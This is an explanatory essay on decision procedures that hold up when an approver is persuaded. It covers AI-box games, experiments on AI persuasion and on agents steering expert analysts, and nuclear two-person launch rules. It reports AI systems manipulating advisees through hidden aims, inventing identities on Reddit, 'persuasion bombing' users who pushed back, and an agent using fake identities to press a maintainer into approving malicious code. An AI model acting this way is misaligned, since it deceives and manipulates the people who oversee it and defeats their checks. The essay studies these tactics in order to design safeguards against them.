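# Decision procedures that do not depend on any one person resisting persuasion

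## Why one persuadable person is a weak safeguard

A decision procedure is a set of rules for who takes part in a decision, what they see, and when the decision takes effect. Some procedures rely on one trusted person not being talked into a mistake. Others still work after someone has been persuaded. For example, a company may require two signatures on a large payment, a court may draw its jurors by lot, and a law may give customers a few days to cancel a contract. These rules also guard against error and theft, but under all of them a persuader gains little by winning over a single person.

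A persuader is a person or AI model trying to get the decision they want. An approver is a person whose consent the procedure requires or counts. An overseer is a person whose job is to check, correct or stop an AI system. Overseers are often also approvers, because many AI systems need approval before they act.

A procedure depends on one person's resistance if a persuader can get a bad decision through by completely convincing a single participant of their choice. It does not if a second approver must still consent, if the convinced person can decide only when a lottery happens to pick them, or if others still have a week to reverse the decision. Such a procedure still depends on people, and a persuader with enough time and access may win over several of them. It also makes good decisions harder to reach, because sound arguments meet the same obstacles as bad ones.

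### The AI-box games

In the best-known early test of whether one person could resist a persuasive AI, a human played the AI. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, was arguing with people who thought a very capable AI would be safe inside sealed hardware, with only a text link to its programmers. He thought it would talk its way out, and they replied that they could always say no. He proposed a game in which he would play the AI and a doubter would play the gatekeeper, the one person able to release it. They would talk in a private chat channel for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay if the gatekeeper had not released him by the end. Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20, and both let him out.

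Outsiders don't know what persuaded the gatekeepers, because the players had agreed to reveal only the outcome. Yudkowsky defended the secrecy by arguing that readers of a transcript would tell themselves they would have held firm. The evidence is thin, and he himself called it "strictly anecdotal". The gatekeepers were risking a few dollars, not an actual catastrophe. When Yudkowsky later played three more games for larger sums, he won one and lost two. Another player, Tuxedage, reported in *AI Box Experiment Update #3* that he had won as the AI and then lost to two opponents who had paid to play. Gatekeepers have also published accounts, such as *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. The games show only that some people who were sure they would not give way did so after a conversation, and that others held out.

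The rules, which Yudkowsky wrote down after the second game, are more instructive than the score because they remove the protections an institution would normally have. The gatekeeper alone decides whether to release the AI, and may neither consult friends nor insist that the AI face a committee. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player may declare that the week has passed. If the gatekeeper runs a test on the AI, the AI player supplies the result. Yudkowsky set these rules because the claim in dispute concerned a single mind. He also listed variants for others to try, including a committee that must agree unanimously or by majority, and one in which the AI can speak secretly with any member, who may then report the conversation to the others, truthfully or not.

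### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

The gatekeepers may have heard good arguments, tricks, or both. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as influence on a belief or action that the other person could, at least in theory, resist. This excludes coercion, which works by threats or offers too strong to refuse, and exploitation, which takes unfair advantage of someone's circumstances. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's own decision-making. Playing on an approver's fear of missing a deadline can be manipulative even if every statement is true. Deception is manipulation that instils a false belief.

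Definitions of manipulation vary. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, defines persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as bypassing that process by deceiving them. A broader definition that also covers flattery and inducing panic suits the study of procedures better, because an approver swayed by either fails as a safeguard just as one who believes a lie does.

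Rational persuasion is hard to separate from manipulation in practice, as El-Sayed and colleagues concede. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence on exercise while shaming the client's body. Rational persuasion can also cause harm. Someone may follow good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal, not knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. A rule that the approver must watch for manipulation therefore still depends on the approver's own alertness. A second signature can be required whether or not anyone has noticed manipulation.

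### The expert-persuader experiments of 2026

For two decades, people debating machine persuasion had little to draw on beyond games and intuition. The most thorough test so far comes from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced models. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people.

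Three of the experiments measured opinions. Each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100. Software then randomly paired them with a human persuader, an AI persuader, or, as a control, a chatbot that discussed a non-political topic. Participants weren't told whether their partner was human. Conversations had at most ten exchanges, and the medians were six exchanges and 14 minutes. Afterwards, participants rated the position again. The AI persuaders were six models from four companies, instructed to persuade by providing information.

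The researchers tried to find people who could win. They started with 132 ordinary online workers, then recruited 87 of the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the ten positions, had three weeks' notice, and were paid for about eight hours of research. A separate experiment included 19 professional canvassers, who had each held a median of roughly 10,000 conversations in their careers. Every group except the ordinary workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

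| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion compared with the control chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament's best performers | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

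The last row covers 43 of the debaters, who came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their past conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. The 4.1-point gap after coaching is measured against the AI in the same experiment. Measured the same way, the gap before coaching was 6.0 points, not 4.6. The debaters themselves improved by about one point, which is small enough to be chance.

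Averages can hide a few very persuasive individuals, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect separately. The highest human estimate, for one of the coached debaters, was 9.9 points, which was 4.0 points below the AI. The conversion rate may be the most relevant figure for approvers. Among participants who began opposed to the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the various groups of humans.

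#### Where the advantage came from

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and took under a second to write, while elite debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. In one condition, the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.7. The restriction changed speed and length together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

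Hackenburg and colleagues think the advantage comes from the number of factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. However, the coached debaters made only about five claims per conversation but still tied with the restricted AI, which suggests that good human persuaders also persuade by some other means.

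It is also unclear why more claims should persuade more. Each claim may add a little, the quantity itself may look like a strong case, or a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that a given listener finds hard to resist. If the last explanation is right, a persuader can make many arguments instead of tailoring one to what it knows about the listener. An earlier AISI study with more than 42,000 British participants fits this explanation. By Simon's account, packing answers with facts made models more persuasive, while adjusting them to people's attitudes and demographics made little difference. El-Sayed and colleagues note that a model in live conversation can still change its approach in response to each reply.

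True and false claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion, and the share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no relation to the listener's sense of having been lied to (a correlation of 0.05). This is a problem for any safeguard that relies on one attentive person, since attention did not help these listeners tell true claims from false ones. However, they had no time or means to check the claims, and an approver often has both.

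The restricted condition also hints that an office could gain some protection by limiting how much a persuader may write and how fast, without anyone needing more willpower. The limit would only bring the persuader down to the level of a well-coached champion debater, who still moved opinion by nearly ten points.

#### Money instead of opinions

People give up nothing by stating an opinion on a rating scale, so the fourth experiment measured donations of real money. Eighteen canvassers from AppcoUK, a British fundraising firm, competed against one AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, to raise money for Save the Children. The firm had collected £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. After a chat of about ten minutes, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence,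 more than three times as much.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, objects that the experiment overstates its result, because results involving fractions of a pound may be a poor guide to real donations. That seems right about the size of the effect. An approver's signature can commit far more than a pound, so we can't assume the threefold advantage would carry over. But the experiment does make it harder to dismiss the opinion results as polite answers to a questionnaire.

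### Doubts about influence outside the laboratory

Hackenburg and colleagues list several limits of their study. The participants were paid volunteers, the persuaders were strangers to them, and they communicated only by text. The software blocked copying and pasting, so the human persuaders could not paste in prepared answers. Experienced negotiators, or people the participants already trusted, might have done better against the AI. The effects also shrank a great deal over the following months.

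It is also unclear whether such persuasion happens much outside studies. Linch weighs the experiments against the apparent lack of real-world effects and places current AI between the median person and the median professional at persuasion, defined broadly to include relationship-building and mass influence. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for signs of it in the 2026 American midterm elections and found few. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about nine-tenths of it on the Republican side, and polls then underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. One campaign that used chatbots to canvass by text message got replies from 1.7 per cent of the voters it targeted. None of the five covert influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations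 spread.

The polling miss and the advertisement are weaker evidence than the reply rate. A polling miss has many possible causes, and an advertisement can't respond to people as someone in a conversation can. The reply rate shows that the attempt failed mostly because people never entered the conversation. Simon's main argument is that persuading someone is easy once you have their attention, which is difficult to get.

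In a field experiment published in November 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a chatbot and gave it to 3,160 registered voters for everyday use. For one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. In a separate group, a single open argument with a chatbot moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. Four in ten people in the secret group never encountered the topic, but that explains only part of the difference, because the estimated effect was just 0.068 even among those whom the arguments reached. A passing remark in a chat about something else seems to persuade far less than a sustained argument.

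One piece of field evidence suggests that laboratory tests can also understate a model's persuasiveness, particularly when researchers forbid it to lie. Linch describes how researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The accounts did better than about 98 per cent of human users, partly by inventing identities such as a trauma counsellor. OpenAI's own test of the same model, in which paid raters judged written arguments in the style of that forum, had put it at about the 78th percentile. But the forum's users had asked to hear arguments, and in that respect they were more like the paid volunteers than like voters.

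The disagreement is thus largely about attention, and an approver, like the paid volunteer, has to attend to the argument. A voter can ignore a text message, which has so far protected the public, but a judge has to hear the parties, a reviewer has to read the proposed code, and an overseer has to read an AI system's request for permission to act. Velez and colleagues measured two effects, and the one for the open conversation is probably closer to the approver's case, although they studied a policy on which few Americans hold firm views.

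Approvers have advantages, such as expertise, a duty to be careful, and the power to demand proof, but none of the experiments above measured how much these help. Experts who work with an AI agent may also defer to it for reasons that have little to do with its arguments. Still, individuals do sometimes resist. In July 2026, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an AI agent under test used fake identities to press a real software maintainer to approve malicious code, and the maintainer refused.

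### Four routes to a group decision

The natural remedy is to require several approvers instead of one. How much that helps depends on the voting rule and on whether the approvers are independent, meaning that persuading one does not make the next more likely to give way. The conversion rates from the AISI and Oxford experiments allow a rough illustration, but they concern political opinions rather than consent to an action, so only the pattern matters.

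If three approvers all start out opposed, and a persuader has probability *p* of winning over each one, the chance of winning over all three is *p*³. If only two need to consent, the persuader's chance of success is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. At the AI's rate of 48 per cent, requiring unanimity cuts the chance of success to about 11 per cent, but the two-of-three rule leaves it at 47 per cent, almost the same as with one approver. At the human rates of 24 to 34 per cent, the two-of-three rule would have reduced it to between 15 and 27 per cent. A majority vote that protects against human persuaders can therefore give almost no protection against one whose chance of winning over each member is close to even.

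All of this assumes that the decision-makers judge independently, and a persuader can undermine this. For example, a panel of three officials might have to decide whether a chemical plant may restart after an accident, while an AI model works for the side that wants approval.

The model may talk to the officials one by one, as in the committee variant that Yudkowsky suggested, with secret conversations allowed. Each conversation runs through a private channel, which lets the persuader reach one approver without the others seeing. The model can tell the engineer that the lawyer is satisfied and tell the lawyer that the engineer is. Personalisation added little in the earlier AISI study, so the greater danger of private talks may be that nobody is present to contradict the model's claims. Still, extra approvers help more here than on any other route, because the model has to persuade each of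 them separately.

If all three officials use the model as their adviser, their mistakes are no longer independent. They can make the same mistake without ever discussing the case, because each has asked the same source. Engineers call such a shared source of error a common cause. In the extreme case, an argument that persuades one official persuades all of them, and the chance of unanimous approval rises from 11 per cent back to 48, the same as with a single official. The arrangement need not look improper, and the officials may well have chosen the adviser because it is usually right.

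The model can also mislead the officials by changing the information they judge. Suppose it writes the inspection summary, or runs the screen that displays the plant's pressure readings, and leaves out a failed valve test. The officials reason carefully, resist all flattery, and still approve the restart. Under El-Sayed and colleagues' definitions, this is manipulation by misrepresentation, and it needs no conversation. The defence has to come from the shared record (the arguments and evidence that all approvers and critics can see) and from someone being able to check that record against the plant itself. Under the AI-box rules, the gatekeeper had no such check because the AI's side supplied every test result.

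Finally, the model may convince one official, who then argues for the restart in the meeting. She does so sincerely and in her own words, with the standing of a colleague of ten years. Her fellow members may not know that the case began with an AI model, and her argument would not break a rule barring the model from contacting them. The essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* raises the related worry that an AI could target a decision-maker's close allies as well as the decision-maker. Hackenburg and colleagues allow that people whom the audience knows and trusts may persuade better than an AI it has never met, and a convinced colleague is such a person. The panel cannot protect itself by forbidding its members to influence one another, since hearing each other's reasons is much of the point of having a panel.

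## A trial of expert analysts advised by an AI agent

In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a randomised trial of how far professional analysts follow the advice of an AI agent. The agent was a model that could write and run code as well as discuss the work. *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* reports that the trial tested a common assumption, that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. The results bear on any panel whose members all consult the same model.

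### The task and the hidden coin flips

In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect, to advise a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative ran a voluntary advisory service for its members, and its board had to decide whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. The board wanted a productivity gain of about 3 to 4 per cent, but never said how to measure productivity. According to *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, 65 per cent of the analysts had a postgraduate degree or at least six years' experience, and all had passed a test of causal inference.

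Each analyst worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had to make four choices. Each choice was between two defensible options, as the list in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) shows.

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Compare how enrolled and other farms changed over time | Compare the farms directly and adjust for their differences |
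| Farms the estimate covers | Enrolled farms only | The full membership |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Bigger producers count for more |

Any one of these choices could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to carry it across the board's threshold.

For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, without falsifying data, and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it. A fifth coin flip decided whether it favoured extending or discontinuing the service. Because the agent's position was set by chance, the merits of the options can't explain any tendency for analysts to agree with it.

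### How far the analysts followed

The analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would have meant no influence. So they were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. In 77 per cent of choices, the agent gave its preference before the analyst had taken a position. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a detailed German account of the trial, adds that many analysts probably had no view at that stage.

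Taking a position beforehand only partly protected analysts from the agent's influence. When the agent disagreed with their position, they switched 60 per cent of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

Following the agent was more sensible than the 86 per cent figure makes it look, because both options were defensible and an analyst with no strong reason to prefer either loses little by accepting a suggestion. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or simply went along. KIberblick reports that on 39 per cent of the choices they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, which looks more like going along. The distinction matters little for a procedure that counts approvals, because either way the approver adds hardly any judgment to the agent's.

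The agent's lean had a weaker effect on the final recommendation. Analysts were 17 points more likely to recommend a policy when the agent favoured it, but the estimate is uncertain (p = 0.069, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7 per cent of the time). The agent also influenced the recommendation through the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for those choices were enough to predict 82 per cent of the recommendations to extend or discontinue, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation. Once the agent had shaped these earlier steps, it hardly needed to argue about the conclusion. A rule that brings in a second person only for the final vote would miss much of this influence.

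The organisation would not have found the influence by asking the analysts either. None of them suspected that the agent had an assigned preference, and 52 per cent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer, so a colleague reading their reasons would have taken them for the analysts' own. Those who had followed the agent's advice every time were as confident as everyone else.

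More expertise may not solve the problem. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report on the trial, says that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably change how far analysts followed the agent's advice. By contrast, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), a study of 20 professionals working on a data-science hiring test, found that experts more often broke the task down and scrutinised the agent's output, but finished less of the task. Participants who delegated more got further but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. The two findings are compatible because expertise helps people catch errors, and there is no error to catch when an analyst is choosing between two defensible options.

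### The analysts without AI, and the trial's limits

Eleven other analysts did the task without AI. According to IT之家, 55 per cent of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with the agent, and they took a median of 90 minutes instead of 65. 新智元 says the eleven chose to work without AI rather than being randomly assigned, so they may have differed from the others to begin with, and 55 per cent of eleven is only six people. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that a panel that banned AI advisers might make more mistakes, even if it became more independent.

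The trial used one task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but not the agricultural setting. Nearly a third of them had at most two years of analysis experience. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. They also work for or with the company that makes the agent, although the result is not favorable to the product.

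A more serious objection is that ordinary agents have no secret instructions to take a side. The researchers partly answered this by testing an agent with no assigned lean. It picked the same five options in 91 per cent of runs, so it has preferences of its own, though it may argue for them less insistently. A fixed preference is perhaps no worse than a random one for a single analyst, but it is much worse for a group of reviewers, because all their agents will tend to favour the same options.

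### What agreement between reviewers is worth

Suppose two reviewers face the same choice, each with their own agent. Each follows their agent 86 per cent of the time, and the reviewers' choices are independent once we know what the agents favour.

If both agents favour the same option, the reviewers agree when both follow the advice (0.86² ≈ 0.74) or both reject it (0.14² ≈ 0.02), which happens about 76 per cent of the time. If the agents favour opposite options, the reviewers agree only when exactly one of them follows the advice, which happens 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 ≈ 24 per cent of the time. Agreement is therefore about three times as common when the agents favour the same option, even though the evidence is identical, and 97 per cent of those agreements are on the option the agents favour. An outsider who knows only that two experts agree has learned very little about the evidence. Adding reviewers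 doesn't help, since at least two out of three would choose an option favoured by all their agents about 95 per cent of the time.

The calculation leaves out that real reviewers talk to each other and that they are easier to sway on some choices than on others. The second omission matters because such variation would push the two rates further apart, above 76 per cent and below 24. But the 86 per cent comes from choices without a right answer. Where the evidence clearly favours one option, reviewers should follow a bad suggestion less often, and their agreement would be better evidence for the option they chose.

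The arithmetic also suggests having the reviewers' agents argue opposite sides as an easy precaution. If the reviewers still agree, at least one of them has rejected the advice. If they disagree, the organisation learns that the result depends on a judgment call. The trial did not include pairs of reviewers, so how well this would work is a guess.

Without an arrangement like this, the leans may well coincide. IT之家 reports the researchers' warning that many teams using one model could produce a false consensus, which could weaken the independence of AI safety reviews. Reviewers may not get varied advice by telling their agents their own beliefs. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes a test that included an anti-immigration belief in two coding agents' instructions. The agents' estimates barely moved, while human researchers' estimates had shifted in line with their own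 attitudes. If reviewers with different politics hand the analysis to agents, they may lose some of the variety that made their agreement informative.

The wording of the task can strongly affect an agent's conclusions, however. In one experiment in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), the conclusions of the model GLM-5.2 differed by 88 percentage points depending on whether the task's framing fitted the model's prior expectations. Specifying the effect to estimate reduced the gap to 72 points, and also saying which variables came after the exposure reduced it to 54. Two reviewers who describe a task differently might therefore get answers that lean in opposite directions because of the wording rather than the evidence.

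### Advisers with a hidden aim

Anthropic's agent was honest and neither of its options was wrong, but neither condition held in an experiment that *PNAS* published in September 2026. In the experiment, described in the earlier preprint *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 participants considered everyday problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a close friend. Each problem came with four possible answers, one of them designed to be the best. Participants rated all four before and after a conversation of at least ten turns with an adviser built on GPT-4o.

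Some participants got a neutral adviser. Others got one with a secret scoring rule, which awarded it 100 points for steering the person to a particular inferior option, 50 for any other inferior option and nothing for the best one. A third version had the same aim and a list of established manipulation tactics. All three versions received the participant's personality traits.

The two advisers with a hidden aim raised the odds of preferring an inferior option by roughly five to eight times, according to the summary of the published version in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). The shift reached 38 percentage points in the financial problems and 20 in the emotional ones. Most participants were still satisfied. In the financial problems, 87 per cent called the adviser with only a hidden aim helpful, compared with 97.5 per cent for the neutral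 one.

The list of tactics did not reliably increase the effect, but it seems to have made people more suspicious. In the financial problems, 29 per cent of the participants who faced the tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13 per cent of those who faced the hidden aim alone. Approvers trained to recognise manipulation might therefore catch an agent that uses such tactics but miss one that simply keeps recommending the wrong thing.

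The choices were hypothetical, with no money at stake, and the products were invented, so participants couldn't look them up. An approver who can check the facts ought to do better, though how much better depends on how they check.

### Why checking may not help

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, a paper at the AI conference AAAI, recruited 106 British freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered surgery, contract law, evidence law and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants gave a first estimate, saw GPT-4's answer and revised their estimate. They then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI before giving a final estimate. They knew that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and its actual accuracy was 75 per cent.

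On average, participants' research made them more confident in the model's answer, even when that answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less in those cases, so the research had some value. But they were right about 74 per cent of the time, slightly less often than if they had copied the model. Many treated a failure to find contradicting evidence as confirmation. One wrote that no information "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct.

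These participants were laypeople given specialist questions, and specialists would presumably have done better in their own fields. But overseers of advanced AI may often be in the same position as the laypeople, checking work they could not have done themselves.

Questioning the model directly can be worse, since it can respond with more arguments for its answer. In *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, Walsh reports on a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers examined 4,339 prompts, many of which questioned the model's suggestions. When a consultant first challenged an answer, the model typically added statistics to support it. After further challenges, its replies included apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but the conclusion stayed the same. If the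 consultant persisted, the replies used an even wider range of appeals. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

The study is better evidence of how the model argued than of how often the consultants wrongly gave in. GPT-4 is also an old model, and newer ones may concede more readily. Even so, the first response is troubling. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, persuasion closely tracked the number of factual claims, so an approver who asks for more justification may be asking for more of what persuades people.

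Recchia and colleagues reanalysed conversations from an earlier experiment on factual questions and found a related pattern. People who reached the right answer had exchanged fewer messages with the model, an average of 4.5 against 5.6. Harder questions probably prompt longer conversations, so this doesn't show that asking did any harm. But it suggests that the earlier experiment's good results may have come from people answering what they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. That strategy gives no protection when the model is wrong about something its overseer doesn't know.

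### Remedies proposed and tested

Herdağdelen and colleagues propose that agents either present the strongest argument for each option or ask for the user's view before giving their own. They also want people to see the decision points as the work proceeds and to state their assumptions. They suggest that organisations decide which choices need a person's own judgment and allow time for it. Turner, a data scientist, would add standing instructions to the agent's configuration file, telling it to make such choices explicit and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. The trial did not test any of these proposals.

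In another study, Recchia and colleagues partly tested presenting both sides, with discouraging results. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people and an older model, they showed half of the participants AI-written arguments for both possible answers. That group was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the other half and 75 per cent for the model alone. In the main experiment, half of the participants also received research questions that the model had written to help them check its answer, but these did not improve accuracy. When the model's answer was wrong, experts judged only 39 per cent of the questions likely to lead a layperson in a useful direction.

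The researchers in Walsh's report recommend checking answers outside the chat and using separate "judge agents" to criticise the first model's output. The freelancers did check outside the chat, but they still grew more confident in wrong answers. A judge agent can raise objections that a person would miss. But if it runs on the same model, it may share the first agent's preferences, which could lead both agents into the same errors.

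Asking people to commit to a view before they see advice has the best experimental support. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university to three groups. One group recorded a teaching plan and a reason for it before seeing AI advice, another saw the advice first, and a third worked without AI. Half of the recommendations were good and half contained a plausible mistake. When the advice was misleading, those who judged first had 1.9 times the odds of choosing both the plan and the reason that experts had marked as correct, and 60 per cent lower odds of copying the bad advice completely.

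When the advice was good, those who judged first did slightly worse. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a real loss, so the rule may make people somewhat slower to accept good advice. The rule is attractive because it works without anyone having to notice manipulation. An organisation only has to withhold the advice until the approver has written down an initial judgment.

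Yan's advice, however, was a fixed text that could not respond to objections. The agent in Anthropic's trial could argue, and when it disagreed with a position an analyst had stated, the analyst gave way 60 per cent of the time. The freelancers, too, had recorded an estimate before they saw GPT-4's answer, and they still became more confident in its mistakes. They knew little about the subjects, so they had little reason to trust their first estimates. Recording a view first probably helps most when the approver knows enough to form one and the adviser cannot reply.

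## The two-person rule for launching nuclear missiles

The officers who would launch America's land-based nuclear missiles work under a two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to act together. Their job is to establish that an order is genuine and then carry it out, not to judge whether launching is a good idea.

Minuteman III missiles are kept in underground silos. Each squadron of 50 missiles has five two-officer crews, each in its own underground control centre. Details have changed since the 1960s, but the main steps can be pieced together from two sources. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes a preserved control centre, and *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) is a study for the Federation of American Scientists.

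1. An alarm sounds and a coded message arrives. It reportedly runs to about 150 characters and contains the strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the missiles.
2. Each officer decodes the message, and the two compare results.
3. They open a safe with two locks, of which each officer can open only one. Inside is a sealed authenticator, a card with a secret code. If it matches the code in the message, the order is genuine.
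4. Each officer takes a launch key and puts it into a console. The key switches are 12 feet apart, so one person can't turn both. The crew also enters the number of the strike plan and unlocks the missiles.
5. At the set time both officers turn their keys together. This sends one "launch vote", and the missiles fly only if a second vote arrives from another crew or from an airborne command post.

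The officers also carried sidearms. A National Park Service history of the Minuteman describes a shift change in which the departing crew handed over a code card, the launch keys and revolvers, and the new officers put their own padlocks on the key box.

The other crews protect against both a rogue crew and a reluctant one. In *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article by Wiese, officers explain that one crew cannot launch alone, but that several crews can override one that tries to block an authorised launch. Any two of the five crews are enough to launch. Knight-Boyle points out that the missiles could still launch even if six of the ten officers refused. To stop them, at least one officer in each of four crews would have to refuse, and even then an aircraft could send the launch signal by radio. The Air Force also screens out officers who might launch without an order or might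 not launch when given one.

### Checking the order, not its merits

The analysts in Anthropic's trial were easy to influence partly because they were choosing between defensible options. A launch officer compares two strings of characters, which either match or don't. A persuader who knows the officer's fears and loyalties can't make a wrong code match. Even a persuader who won over all ten officers would still lack the codes that unlock the missiles.

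The system is meant to work that way, but Bruce Blair, a launch officer in the 1970s who later studied nuclear command for Congress, said he had found a way to launch his missiles without authorisation. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) gives the number of missiles as 200 in one place and 150 in another.

The crews also give no protection against a genuine order that is a mistake. Knight-Boyle writes that officers in a bunker have almost no context for an order. They don't know why the president gave it or whether the country is under attack, so they can't judge whether it is lawful, let alone wise. They have to presume that somebody above them has.

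### One person at the top

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. Here too, the formal check is on authenticity: the president proves his identity by reading out a code from a card known as the biscuit. He may consult advisers, but according to the Congressional Research Service, he needs nobody's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule him. In Radiolab's *Nukes* (2017), William Perry, a former defence secretary, answered yes when asked whether a president could still launch if everybody in the room thought it was a bad idea.

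Presidential control of nuclear weapons began as a restraint on generals. Harry Truman took control in August 1945, after the first two bombs were dropped, partly because others had made so many of the decisions. He had read a memo at his first full briefing on the bomb that April. It began by predicting that the bomb would shorten the war and save American lives, and the rest was written as if its use against Japan were settled. Knight-Boyle argues that this framing left Truman little to decide. If so, his advisers hardly needed to argue for using the bomb.

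A president facing an attack today would depend at least as much on how other people framed the decision. Analysts estimate that he would have less than ten minutes to decide, using a book of prepared strike options that a former military aide compared to a "Denny's breakfast menu". Perry and his co-author Tom Collina argue that such arrangements push a president towards launching before the enemy missiles land. The Congressional Research Service notes that other analysts disagree, saying that he can always wait and that he and his advisers would be unlikely to interpret an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack.

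The warning system compares data from infrared satellites with data from ground radars, which work on different physical principles, so one fault is unlikely to cause errors in both. But the radars may not detect a missile until about ten minutes after launch, and a president under pressure could decide before they do.

In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Dumbacher says that American policy forbids letting AI make the decision to launch, a commitment that Presidents Biden and Xi echoed in 2024. She thinks the main danger from AI is that false information could enter the intelligence or command systems. Requiring a human to decide does little to reduce that danger, because the false information would mislead the person deciding.

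If no attack is under way and the president raises the subject himself, officials have more time and would probably use it. General Robert Kehler, who once commanded the nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that he would have asked why they were having the conversation at all. Officials have also improvised safeguards. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, was worried about Richard Nixon's behaviour and told commanders to check any launch order with him or the secretary of state. General Mark Milley gave similar advice near the end of Donald Trump's first term. Knight-Boyle notes that their subordinates would not have been obliged to comply. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service thinks doubts about an order's legality are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

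A war would weaken these checks. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that he was not very worried about a president going mad in peacetime, but that there was little protection against one "being erratic in a war".

### Harold Hering's question

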